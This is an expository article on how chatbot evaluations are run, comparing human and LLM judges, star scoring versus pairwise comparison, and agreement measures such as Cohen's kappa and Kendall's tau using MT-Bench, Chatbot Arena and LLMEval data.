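# Manual and automatic evaluation of chatbots: how the judge, the scoring format and the ranking method change the result

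## The choices in a chatbot evaluation, and the study that compared them

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. The chatbots in wide use today run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a given text. Researchers compare chatbots by asking them all the same questions and rating the answers. The evaluation is manual if people do the rating and automatic if a program does.

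A chatbot's answer is easy to rate when the question has one correct answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give an example from economics. They asked two models a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply when the US central bank buys bonds. Both answered that it increases, which a program can check against an answer key. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated itself about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B with further training on conversations, explained possible effects on interest rates, prices and jobs. Vicuna's answer is plainly more useful, but an answer key couldn't establish that, because countless other sets of examples would have been just as good. A person or a program has to read and judge the answers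 to an open-ended question like this.

### Why counting shared words falls short

Researchers in machine translation met a similar difficulty much earlier and found a cheap way around it. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed scoring a machine's translation by its closeness to one or more translations by people, the references. A program counts how many of the machine's words, and how many of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in any single reference. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", an output that consists of "the" seven times therefore scores 2/7 on single words, where a naive count would give it 7/7. Write p₁ to p₄ for the matching shares of runs of one to four words, c for the total length of the machine's text over the whole test set, and r for the total length of the references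 closest to it in length. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, a penalty on texts that are too short, equals 1 if c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 1. Two years later *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of similar measures for summaries, which count the words, word pairs and longer sequences that a program's summary shares with summaries written by people.

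Both scores rest on the assumption that a good text shares many words with the reference. This is reasonable for translation, where the source sentence fixes the meaning, but much less so for conversation. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which a friend suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active. The chatbot's reply, which agrees and mentions a film about Turing, is sensible but has a BLEU score of 0.

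Liu and colleagues then had people rate chatbot replies and correlated those ratings with the automatic scores, where 1 would mean that both put the replies in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. On conversations from Twitter, BLEU with runs of up to four words reached 0.34 and ROUGE 0.12. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, the figures were 0.12 and 0.05, too low to distinguish from chance. When the researchers split their human raters into two groups, the two groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. Comparing scores reply by reply is a stricter test than BLEU was designed for. Papineni and colleagues wanted it to match human judgment on average over a whole test set, and expected it to be less accurate on single sentences. An average might in principle still put chatbots in the right order, although it has a weak basis if sensible replies can score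 zero.

BLEU did better in a more recent study. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers on which members of the public had voted, and had strong language models write five reference answers to each question. The answer with the higher BLEU score was the one people preferred in 74.2% of cases. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the votes 65.1% of the time, and a reward model (a model that learns from people's past choices to predict new ones) with 8 billion parameters matched them 76.7% of the time. Word overlap can therefore help predict which open-ended answers people prefer, provided the references are good. With a single reference from a very weak model, agreement fell to 60.9%, lower than for always picking the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same correct result can be written in many ways. The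 method still needs a capable model to write the references, though not to judge the answers.

### Judge, format and ranking

Anyone who evaluates chatbots on open-ended answers has to decide who judges the answers, how the judge records a verdict, and how to combine the verdicts into a ranking.

The judge can be an onsite annotator, a crowd worker, a public annotator or an LLM judge. Onsite annotators are recruited by the researchers and grade under their instructions. Crowd workers do small tasks for pay through an online service, while public annotators vote on an open website without being recruited. An LLM judge is a language model given instructions (a prompt) to score or compare other models' answers. Zheng and colleagues regard human evaluation as the gold standard but call it exceptionally slow and costly, so LLM judges are attractive mainly because they are faster and cheaper.

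An invented example shows what the two common formats record. Suppose a user asks two chatbots why the sky is blue. Chatbot A answers, "Air scatters blue light more than red light." Chatbot B answers, "Air scatters blue light far more than red light, so blue reaches your eyes from every part of the sky. The sea is blue for the same reason." B explains more, but its last sentence is mostly wrong. Water looks blue mainly because it absorbs red light.

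In star scoring the judge gives each answer its own marks on a fixed scale, here one to three stars on each of five criteria. One judge might fill in the form like this:

| Answer | Correctness | Fluency | Informativeness | Logic | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 |

B has the higher average, and the form shows why. B lost a star for the mistake and gained two for the explanation. But the margin is small. If a stricter judge had given B one star for correctness, both answers would have averaged 2.6, even though they are obviously different.

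In pairwise comparison, the judge reads A and B together and records which is better, or that they tie. A judge who treats the mistake about the sea as decisive picks A, and one who wants an explanation picks B. The record shows only the verdict, not the reason or the margin. It also doesn't show how good the answers are, because B can be better when both are excellent or both are dreadful. The advantage is that the judge never has to decide what a rating such as two stars means.

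The formats also require different amounts of work. If n chatbots answer a question, star scoring takes n gradings, while judging every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 12 chatbots, that is 12 gradings or 66 comparisons per question.

One simple way to rank chatbots from star ratings is to average each chatbot's ratings and sort the averages. Ranking them from comparisons requires a rule for combining the results. A points system adds 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, is updated after every comparison and changes more when the result is more surprising. The Bradley–Terry model estimates one strength per chatbot from all the comparisons at once. These rules can produce different rankings from the same verdicts.

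Two projects that began in 2023 made these choices differently, and both have become standard references. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, each with a follow-up that builds on the chatbot's earlier answer. Zheng and colleagues used it to test LLM judges in both formats, with about 3,000 votes by human experts as the standard. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor puts any question to two anonymous chatbots, votes for the better answer and only then learns their names (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, now called Arena, has more than 82 million (Arena, 2026).

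The strong judge of 2023 was GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. Later models have replaced it, and chatbots have advanced a long way. For the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), reported that three of Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places in Arena's overall ranking. The 2023 studies' findings about GPT-4's behavior as a judge may therefore not hold for its successors. Their findings about human judges and scoring formats are less likely to go out of date.

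### The design of LLMEval

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena show the results of particular combinations of judge and format. To learn how much the combination itself matters, researchers have to evaluate the same answers with several combinations. A group based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai did this in 2023 and described the work in *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had divided the subject into what, where and how to evaluate in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The Fudan group argued that researchers had mostly worked on what and where to evaluate and had seldom discussed how, by which the group meant the kind of judge, the scoring method and the ranking method.

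Their study had two rounds. For LLMEval-1, in May 2023, they collected answers from 12 chatbots to 453 questions in Chinese. The questions covered 17 types of task, including factual questions, reading comprehension, summarizing, mathematics, programming and writing poems. That gave 453 × 12 = 5,436 answers to grade one by one. Since 12 chatbots can be paired in 66 ways, it also gave 453 × 66 = 29,898 pairs of answers to compare. The group used the five criteria from the example about the sky.

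The group wanted the public to take part, so it chose questions for LLMEval-1 that almost anybody could judge. LLMEval (2023) acknowledged in its introduction to the second round that such questions do not show how much the chatbots know. LLMEval-2 therefore focused on the help that undergraduate and graduate students might want from a chatbot. Twenty chatbots answered its 480 questions, 40 in each of 12 academic subjects. About 25 to 30 of the questions in each subject were objective, with a definite right answer, and the other 10 to 15 or so were subjective.

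Two chemistry questions that LLMEval published show the difference. One asks for the equation for the industrial production of chlorine, and in the other a student asks for advice on studying organic chemistry. The sample answer to the chlorine question is fluent but wrong. Its equation shows hydrogen chloride and sodium hydroxide reacting to give salt, water and chloride ions, with no chlorine gas, whereas industry makes the gas by passing a current through brine. A casual visitor to a website could easily miss the error.

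In LLMEval-2, people and GPT-4 both graded the answers, using points instead of stars. An objective answer could earn up to 3 points for correctness and 2 for a sound explanation. A subjective answer could earn up to 14 points, with 5 for accuracy and 3 each for informativeness, fluency and logical coherence. Each chatbot's points in a subject were converted to a percentage of the maximum, and its final score was the average over the 12 subjects. Because a subjective question was worth nearly three times as much as an objective one, subjective questions made up roughly half or more of the marks in each subject, even though there were fewer of them.

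Over the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues report, 2,186 people took part and produced 243,337 manual annotations, and GPT-4 added 57,511 automatic ones. For a study of method this is a large body of data, and most of what it can say about judges and formats comes from the five settings of LLMEval-1:

| Judge | Star scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Onsite annotators | yes | no |
| Crowd workers | no | yes |
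| Public annotators | no | yes |
| GPT-4 | yes | yes |

No human group in the table used both scoring formats. The onsite annotators gave only stars, while the crowd workers and the public made only comparisons. If the onsite annotators are more consistent than the crowd workers, for instance, LLMEval-1 cannot show whether the cause is the people and their instructions or the use of stars. LLMEval-2 does not fill this gap because it gave points to each answer separately and had no comparisons.

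Researchers pair judges and formats in this way for practical reasons. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for visitors to Chatbot Arena because it is hard to hold many people to one grading standard. Researchers who recruit their own annotators can explain a scale to them. This pairing can help produce a good ranking, but it makes it hard to tell how much the ranking depends on the judges and how much on the format.

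Several narrower comparisons remain sound. Crowd workers and the public used the same format, so a difference between them comes from who they were and the conditions under which they judged. GPT-4 can be compared with the onsite annotators on star ratings, and with the crowd workers and the public on pairwise comparisons. GPT-4 was the only judge in LLMEval-1 to use both formats on the same answers, so only its results isolate the effect of the format. Other studies are needed to determine whether people would react to a change of format as GPT-4 did.

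## What "agreement" between judges measures

Researchers who want to know whether an LLM judge can stand in for people usually report how well its verdicts agree with human verdicts. Agreement can be measured in two ways, and a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Item-level agreement is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same answer or pair of answers. Ranking agreement is how similar the chatbot rankings produced from their verdicts are. The best-known MT-Bench figures are item-level, while the LLMEval group also compared rankings.

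### Agreement on single verdicts

Suppose a person and an LLM judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, with these invented results:

| | LLM judge: A | LLM judge: B | LLM judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: A | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| Person: B | 6 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| Person: tie | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the number of identical verdicts divided by the number of items, here (30 + 30 + 12)/100 = 72%.

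Some of those matches would occur even if the LLM judge ignored the answers and picked verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. In the example both judges choose A 40% of the time, so they would both choose A by chance in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. The same goes for B, and ties add 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. That makes p_e 0.36 and κ = (0.72 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.56. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

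Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole collection. For two judges and unordered verdicts, alpha is very close to kappa. Norman and colleagues note that alpha also handles more than two judges and ordered scales such as star ratings.

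On an ordered scale, the researcher can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Suppose two annotators rate four answers with stars. Both give the first three answers one, two and three stars respectively, but one annotator gives the fourth answer two stars and the other gives it three. If a disagreement counts as the square of the difference in stars, D_o is 1/4 = 0.25. The eight ratings form 28 possible pairs, whose squared differences average 1.39, so α = 1 − 0.25/1.39 = 0.82. If the fourth answer's ratings were one and three stars instead, percentage agreement would still be 75% and ordinary kappa would still be 0.64, but alpha would fall to 0.42.

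A weighted version of kappa works on the same principle. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) used it in a test of whether chatbots notice needs that a user has not stated. People and GPT-5.4 graded answers as pass, partial or fail. GPT-5.4 gave the same grade as the majority of human raters on 29 of 45 answers, or 64%. Only three of the other 16 answers received a pass from one side and a fail from the other, and the weighted kappa was 0.59.

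Correcting for chance can make agreement look low when most verdicts are the same. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well chatbots follow complicated instructions, about 90% of the items that reached an LLM judge passed, so two judges would agree on about 85% of them by chance. The two judges that agreed most often did so on about 94% of items, but their kappa was 0.64. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha for this reason. When raw agreement is high, a low kappa may mean only that the judges had few chances to show they could tell good answers from bad.

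### Agreement on rankings

Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations compare two orderings of the same chatbots. Both run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. If no chatbots share a rank, the formulas are

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

For Spearman's ρ, d is the difference between a chatbot's two ranks and n is the number of chatbots. For Kendall's τ, C is the number of chatbot pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, and D is the number ordered in opposite ways.

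Suppose people rank five chatbots P, Q, R, S, T from best to worst, and two LLM judges each make a different mistake:

| Judge's ranking | Σd² | Spearman's ρ | Reversed pairs | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, P, S, R, T | 4 | 0.8 | 2 of 10 | 0.6 |
| Q, R, P, S, T | 6 | 0.7 | 2 of 10 | 0.6 |

One judge swaps two pairs of neighbors, and the other moves P from first place to third. Kendall's τ is the same for both because each judge reverses the order of two pairs. Spearman's ρ is lower for the second judge because it gives more weight to larger moves. Both measures are coarse with so few chatbots. Each reversed pair lowers τ by 0.2 here, compared with 0.03 for the 12 chatbots of LLMEval-1.

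### GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the two-turn questions from six chatbots: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The human judges were 58 experts, mostly graduate students, who each judged at least 20 questions. They read instructions much like GPT-4's and could see a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. They defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person, or two different randomly chosen people, give the same verdict on a random question.

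These are the results for the first turn of each conversation:

| Judges | Agreement with ties | Votes | Agreement without ties | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (comparing pairs) and people | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| GPT-4 (scoring answers separately) and people | 60% | 1,280 | 85% | 739 |
| Claude-v1 (comparing pairs) and people | 54% | 1,341 | 85% | 648 |
| People with each other | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |

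Zheng and colleagues stressed the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people, which is above the 81% between people. But the 85% excludes ties, which leaves only 859 of the 1,343 votes, or 64%. In the other 484, the person, GPT-4 or both did not pick a winner. The percentages imply about 886 matches among all the votes and 730 among those without ties. The difference is about 156 matches, so GPT-4 and people agreed on only about a third of the 484 excluded votes.

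Excluding ties can hide a large difference between judges. Claude-v1 matches GPT-4's 85% agreement when ties are excluded but is 12 points behind when they are included. It often changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. The researchers counted these cases as ties, so fewer than half of the votes remained once ties were excluded. Agreement without ties measures how good a judge's clear verdicts are, so a reader also needs to know how many clear verdicts there were.

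Chance accounts for part of the difference between the two columns. Zheng and colleagues give the agreement of two random judges as 33% with three possible verdicts and 50% with two. Substituting these rates for p_e in the kappa formula gives GPT-4's agreement with people as (0.66 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.49 with ties and (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70 without. The values for agreement between people are 0.45 and 0.62. These calculations assume that judges use every verdict equally often, so the results are not strictly Cohen's kappas. They still show that a good part of the rise from 66% to 85% remains after the correction, and this part comes from removing the hard cases.

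The evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people more than they agree with each other is also weaker than it looks. On second turns, people agreed with each other 67% of the time and with GPT-4 66% of the time if ties count, and 82% and 85% if they don't. The comparison favors GPT-4, because a judge that sides with the majority will seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues point out that if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but if GPT-4 votes A, it matches two of the three people. On first turns, individual people's votes matched the majority's verdict 81% of the time with ties and 90% without. The researchers treat these figures as the upper limit for any judge, and GPT-4's 66% and 85% are below them.

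*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports the same problem in studies of LLM judges for programming tasks such as summarizing code. When human raters disagree, an LLM judge compared with their pooled label often appears to match or beat people. On MT-Bench itself, *Rating Roulette* (2025) calculated a higher alpha among people (0.48) than between GPT-4 and people (0.40). The raw agreement behind these values is 83% among people and 67% between GPT-4 and people. The 83% resembles Zheng and colleagues' figure without ties, and the 67% resembles their figure with ties, so this comparison may be uneven too. The safest reading is that GPT-4 agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did.

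Some of the disagreements were evidently close calls. When a labeler's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's explanation to the labeler. The labelers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

In a sample of 3,066 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 64% of the time with ties included and 87% with ties excluded, which left 1,944 votes. Corrected for chance at the same rates as before, these values are 0.46 and 0.74. GPT-3.5 reached 54% and 83%, so excluding ties again narrowed the gap between the judges. Zheng and colleagues gave no human baseline for the Arena, so it is unclear how close 87% is to the rate at which a second visitor would have agreed.

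More capable judges have not scored much above these levels on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges, the newest from early 2026, on 2,391 of its comparisons. When pairs that people had called ties were excluded, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time. Their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap between agreement and kappa to chance agreement. But chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The kappas were probably calculated with ties included, as GPT-4's 0.49 was.

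The same judges' kappas varied much more on JudgeBench, from 0.27 to 0.88. JudgeBench has 350 items, labeled by which answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88 on JudgeBench and 0.49 on MT-Bench, so its low MT-Bench score is unlikely to mean that it judges poorly in general. When labelers disagree with each other, this limits how well any judge can agree with them.

Agreement also depends on which chatbots the judges compare. Zheng and colleagues calculated it for each pair of chatbots, excluding ties, and found that it rose from 70% when the two had similar win rates to nearly 100% when one was far better. The chatbots in MT-Bench varied widely in quality. When GPT-4 scored their answers from 1 to 10, LLaMA-13B averaged 2.6 and GPT-4 itself averaged 9.0. An equally good judge should show lower agreement on a test with only strong, closely matched chatbots.

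Recent Arena data fit this expectation. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that Arena's own staff had 12 language models judge 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. Even when all 12 picked the same answer, the visitor had picked it only 60.6% of the time. Narrower gaps between chatbots could explain part of the drop from 87% in 2023, although the two analyses may treat ties differently.

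### Why item-level agreement can mislead about rankings

A ranking depends on the total of many verdicts, so it matters whether a judge's disagreements with people cancel out. For example, if people compare chatbots X and Y on 100 questions and prefer X on 60, an LLM judge could disagree with them on 40 questions, 20 in each direction, and still prefer X on 60. It would rank X first, as people do, with an item-level agreement of only 60%. Another judge might disagree on just 20 questions, all of them ones where people preferred X. Its item-level agreement would be 80%, but it would prefer X on only 40 questions and rank Y first. Kappa would also be higher for the judge with the wrong ranking, at 0.62 compared with 0.17.

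Both outcomes occur with real judges. In *ComplexIF*, kappas were between 0.53 and 0.64, yet the rankings of 14 models were almost identical, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. A program decided some of the items, so those verdicts were the same under every judge, which probably made the rankings more similar. Harfi and colleagues had three LLM judges grade seven models and found kappas of 0.35 to 0.46 between judges, with Spearman correlations of 0.64 to 0.89.

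Han and Kim measured both kinds of agreement against human votes. They had five LLM judges re-judge 4,000 Arena comparisons from 2025 among nine chatbots, using only votes that picked a winner. Nine chatbots form 36 pairs, so each τ corresponds to a number of pairs that the judge and the voters ranked in opposite orders:

| LLM judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's τ with voters' ranking | Reversed pairs |
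|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

Every kappa is low, partly because each comparison has only one visitor's vote, and single votes are noisy. Two of the judges still reproduced the voters' ranking almost exactly. The judges with higher kappas also produced better rankings, so item-level agreement was informative here, but no general rule predicts how good a judge's ranking will be from a kappa of 0.2 or 0.3. Han and Kim ran GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, so its result may not be typical of the model.

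Some disagreements went consistently in one direction, like those of the second judge in the invented example. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine chatbots, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would not remove this kind of error.

Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha give every pair of items the same weight, however far apart the items are in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that a wrong verdict on two nearly equal items does little harm to a ranking, because people's own verdicts on such a pair are close to a coin toss and errors in both directions tend to average out. A verdict against a clearly better item is more damaging because it pulls that item toward the wrong rank.

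Brocai and Becker tested the argument in a simulation. They gave each item a true strength and drew human verdicts at random, making the stronger item more likely to win the larger the gap in strength, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. They then created judges that all matched exactly 60% of the human verdicts. Some made their errors evenly across all pairs, and others made them mainly on pairs far apart in strength. The more errors a judge made on far-apart pairs, the less its ranking resembled the true one, even though it made fewer errors on close pairs.

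An agreement of 60% is low and corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2 when two verdicts are equally common. That is near the level of Han and Kim's judges but far below GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench. Brocai and Becker found that the differences between their simulated judges shrink as agreement rises, because all the rankings approach the correct one. The simulation therefore matters most when item-level agreement is modest.

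They also tested six small language models on real texts with human ratings. One collection held 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, the other 200 student essays with grades. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The researchers recorded its consistency, meaning how often it chose the same text after the swap, and how closely its final ranking followed the human one. The six models and two collections made 12 cases. Across them, the Spearman correlations between consistency and ranking accuracy were as follows:

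| Pairs on which consistency was measured | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.56 |
| Closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 |
| Most distant quarter of pairs | 0.90 |

Only the last was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma-3-4B is the most extreme case. On the school texts, its verdict stayed the same in 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two models' rankings were about equally close to the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69).

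This supports the argument less strongly than the simulation suggests. Consistency is a judge's agreement with itself, so a consistent judge can still be wrong. With only 12 cases, the 0.56 for all pairs could reflect a real, moderate relationship that the test was too small to confirm. The items were also school texts and essays rather than chatbot answers, because Brocai and Becker needed a human rating for every text to know how far apart any two were.

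Evaluators also cannot ignore close pairs, which Brocai and Becker themselves expect to matter more on leaderboards where the best models are nearly equal. Close pairs decide which chatbot comes first on those leaderboards, but misjudging one barely lowers a rank correlation. If a judge ranks nine chatbots exactly as people do except for swapping the top two, Kendall's τ is still 0.94.

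## Onsite annotators, crowd workers and the public as judges

An LLM judge's agreement with people is measured against the ratings of a particular group, called the panel, such as graduate students, paid workers or visitors to a website. LLMEval-1 had several panels. Three onsite annotators graded each of the 5,436 answers, for a total of 16,308 gradings. At least three crowd workers or visitors compared each of the 29,898 pairs, for a total of at least 89,694 comparisons.

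### LLMEval's measures of annotator quality

Zhang and colleagues measured each annotator's accuracy and consistency. For accuracy they needed a standard, so they averaged the scores that several annotators had given. An annotation with score s counts as correct if

|s − m| < σ

where m is the average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. An annotator's accuracy is the share of his or her annotations that are correct. To compare people with GPT-4, the researchers included GPT-4's own annotations in the average. They left out anyone with fewer than five annotations.

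To measure consistency, they repeated about 2% of the tasks and checked whether the annotator gave the same verdict again. In their example, an annotator who sees one task four times and answers 1, 1, 1 and 0 has a consistency of 75%.

The onsite annotators had an average accuracy of 0.892, and the least accurate scored 0.825. Among public annotators, the lowest accuracy was 0 and the lowest consistency was 0.3. That consistency is about what random clicking would produce, since a visitor clicking at random on a task shown twice would repeat the verdict a third of the time with three options and a quarter of the time with four. Zhang and colleagues concluded that onsite annotators are the best human judges and public annotators the worst.

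The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the researchers do not say which annotations σ covers. Suppose three onsite annotators and GPT-4 give an answer 3, 3, 3 and 2 stars. The average is 2.75, so the two-star rating is 0.75 away. The standard deviation of these four ratings is 0.43, so the two-star rating counts as incorrect. But in a large collection where one, two and three stars are equally common, the standard deviation is 0.82, and the same rating counts as correct. If the researchers calculated σ separately for each answer, four identical ratings would all count as incorrect, because σ would be 0 and no difference can be smaller than 0. They therefore probably used a larger collection or made an exception for unanimous ratings.

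"Accuracy" here means closeness to the consensus. If three judges give a fluent answer three stars for correctness, and a fourth looks up the facts, finds a serious error and gives it one star, the average is 2.5. The careful judge is 1.5 stars away and counts as incorrect, while the other three are 0.5 away and count as correct. The onsite annotators also had a financial reason to stay close to the consensus, because they knew in advance that they would lose part of their small cash payment if their consistency with other users was low.

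The scoring format also affects accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy was 0.908 with stars and 0.688 with comparisons, so a large gap can appear even when the judge is the same. Stars may have made agreement easier. On harmlessness, for example, the onsite annotators gave all 12 chatbots average scores between 2.83 and 2.96 stars, so anyone who always gave three stars would rarely have been far from the average. The crowd workers and the public gave one overall verdict on each pair, so they had no such easy criterion.

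The lowest public scores are also weak evidence about typical visitors, because some visitors made very few annotations. A visitor whose verdicts are correct 60% of the time has about a 1% chance of getting five annotations all wrong and scoring 0. Consistency is estimated from even less data, since a person who completes 50 tasks sees only about one repeated task.

Crowd workers and the public both made comparisons, while onsite annotators gave stars, so the evidence that the public did worse than crowd workers is stronger than the evidence that onsite annotators did best. Despite careless votes, the comparisons and the stars produced similar rankings of the 12 chatbots, with a Spearman correlation of 0.938. Both put GPT-4 first and GPT-3.5 second. The largest changes from stars to comparisons were ChatYuan-Large's rise from joint tenth to eighth and Xunfei-xinghuo's fall from third to fifth.

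### Arena voters and experts

A better test of public annotators would compare their votes with the verdicts of people who had checked the facts. Chiang and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena. They took a random sample of 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo had faced either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, acted as experts. They judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, used search engines to check facts, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. GPT-4 judged the same battles. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed:

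| Judges | Battles with Llama-2-13B | Battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 and voters | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 and expert 1 | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 and expert 2 | 78.5% | 79.3% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They reported that voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and attributed this gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But the gap varied greatly with the opponent. The experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 points more often than with the voters in the battles against Llama-2-13B, while expert 2 agreed more often with the voters than with expert 1 in the battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

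The agreement percentages also look better than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo won most battles. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the time according to the voters and 89.4% according to expert 1. If there were no ties, two judges who favored it at these rates without reading the answers would agree about 75% of the time, slightly more than the 72.8% observed. The two experts would agree 79% of the time by chance, well below their actual 89.8%. Ties would lower these chance levels, so the voters may have done somewhat better than chance. Still, their agreement with expert 1 mostly reflects a shared view that GPT-4-Turbo is the stronger model, so it is weak evidence that voters can tell which individual answers are better.

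Voters also gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead than the experts did:

| Judge | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 79.4% |

Careless voting would have this effect, since random votes pull a win rate toward 50%. If the experts' average of 88% against Llama-2-13B were right, 18% of the votes would have to be random to bring it down to 81%. Random votes do not reverse a lead, but an error that many voters share, such as overlooking false statements in a fluent answer, could reverse a narrow one. GPT-4 also gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead than the experts did, so carelessness is not the only possible explanation.

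An Arena voter can sometimes judge better than the experts, because the voter wrote the question and knows what they wanted from the answer. Most disagreements between the two experts arose because the question had no single correct answer. Voters may not be typical users, though. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy testing new models. Reiter argues in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?* that the usual alternatives, students, colleagues and crowd workers, are unlikely to represent a system's real users. A panel that is good at finding factual errors may therefore misjudge what users find helpful.

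### Professional translators and crowd workers on one scale

LLMEval's panels differed in both people and format. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by giving crowd workers and professional translators the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation. Both groups rated ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. Most sets came from machine translation systems and the rest from human translators.

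For a standard, the researchers asked other professional translators to mark the errors in each passage. A minor error usually cost 1 point, a major error cost 5, and a passage too garbled to analyze cost 25. Ten sets of translations form 45 pairs, and the published averages show how many pairs each group put in the opposite order to the error counts:

| Group using the 0–6 scale | English to German | Chinese to English |
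|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professional translators | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45, with one tie |

The crowd workers' ranking for Chinese was not much better than a random order, which would reverse about half of the pairs. They ranked a machine translation system first that came seventh by error count, and they ranked one of the two human translations seventh. Their average scores all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so they hardly distinguished good translations from poor ones.

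Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. One set of German translations, which linguists had reworded as freely as they could, supports this. The crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translation systems, while the professionals ranked it third, behind only the other two human translations.

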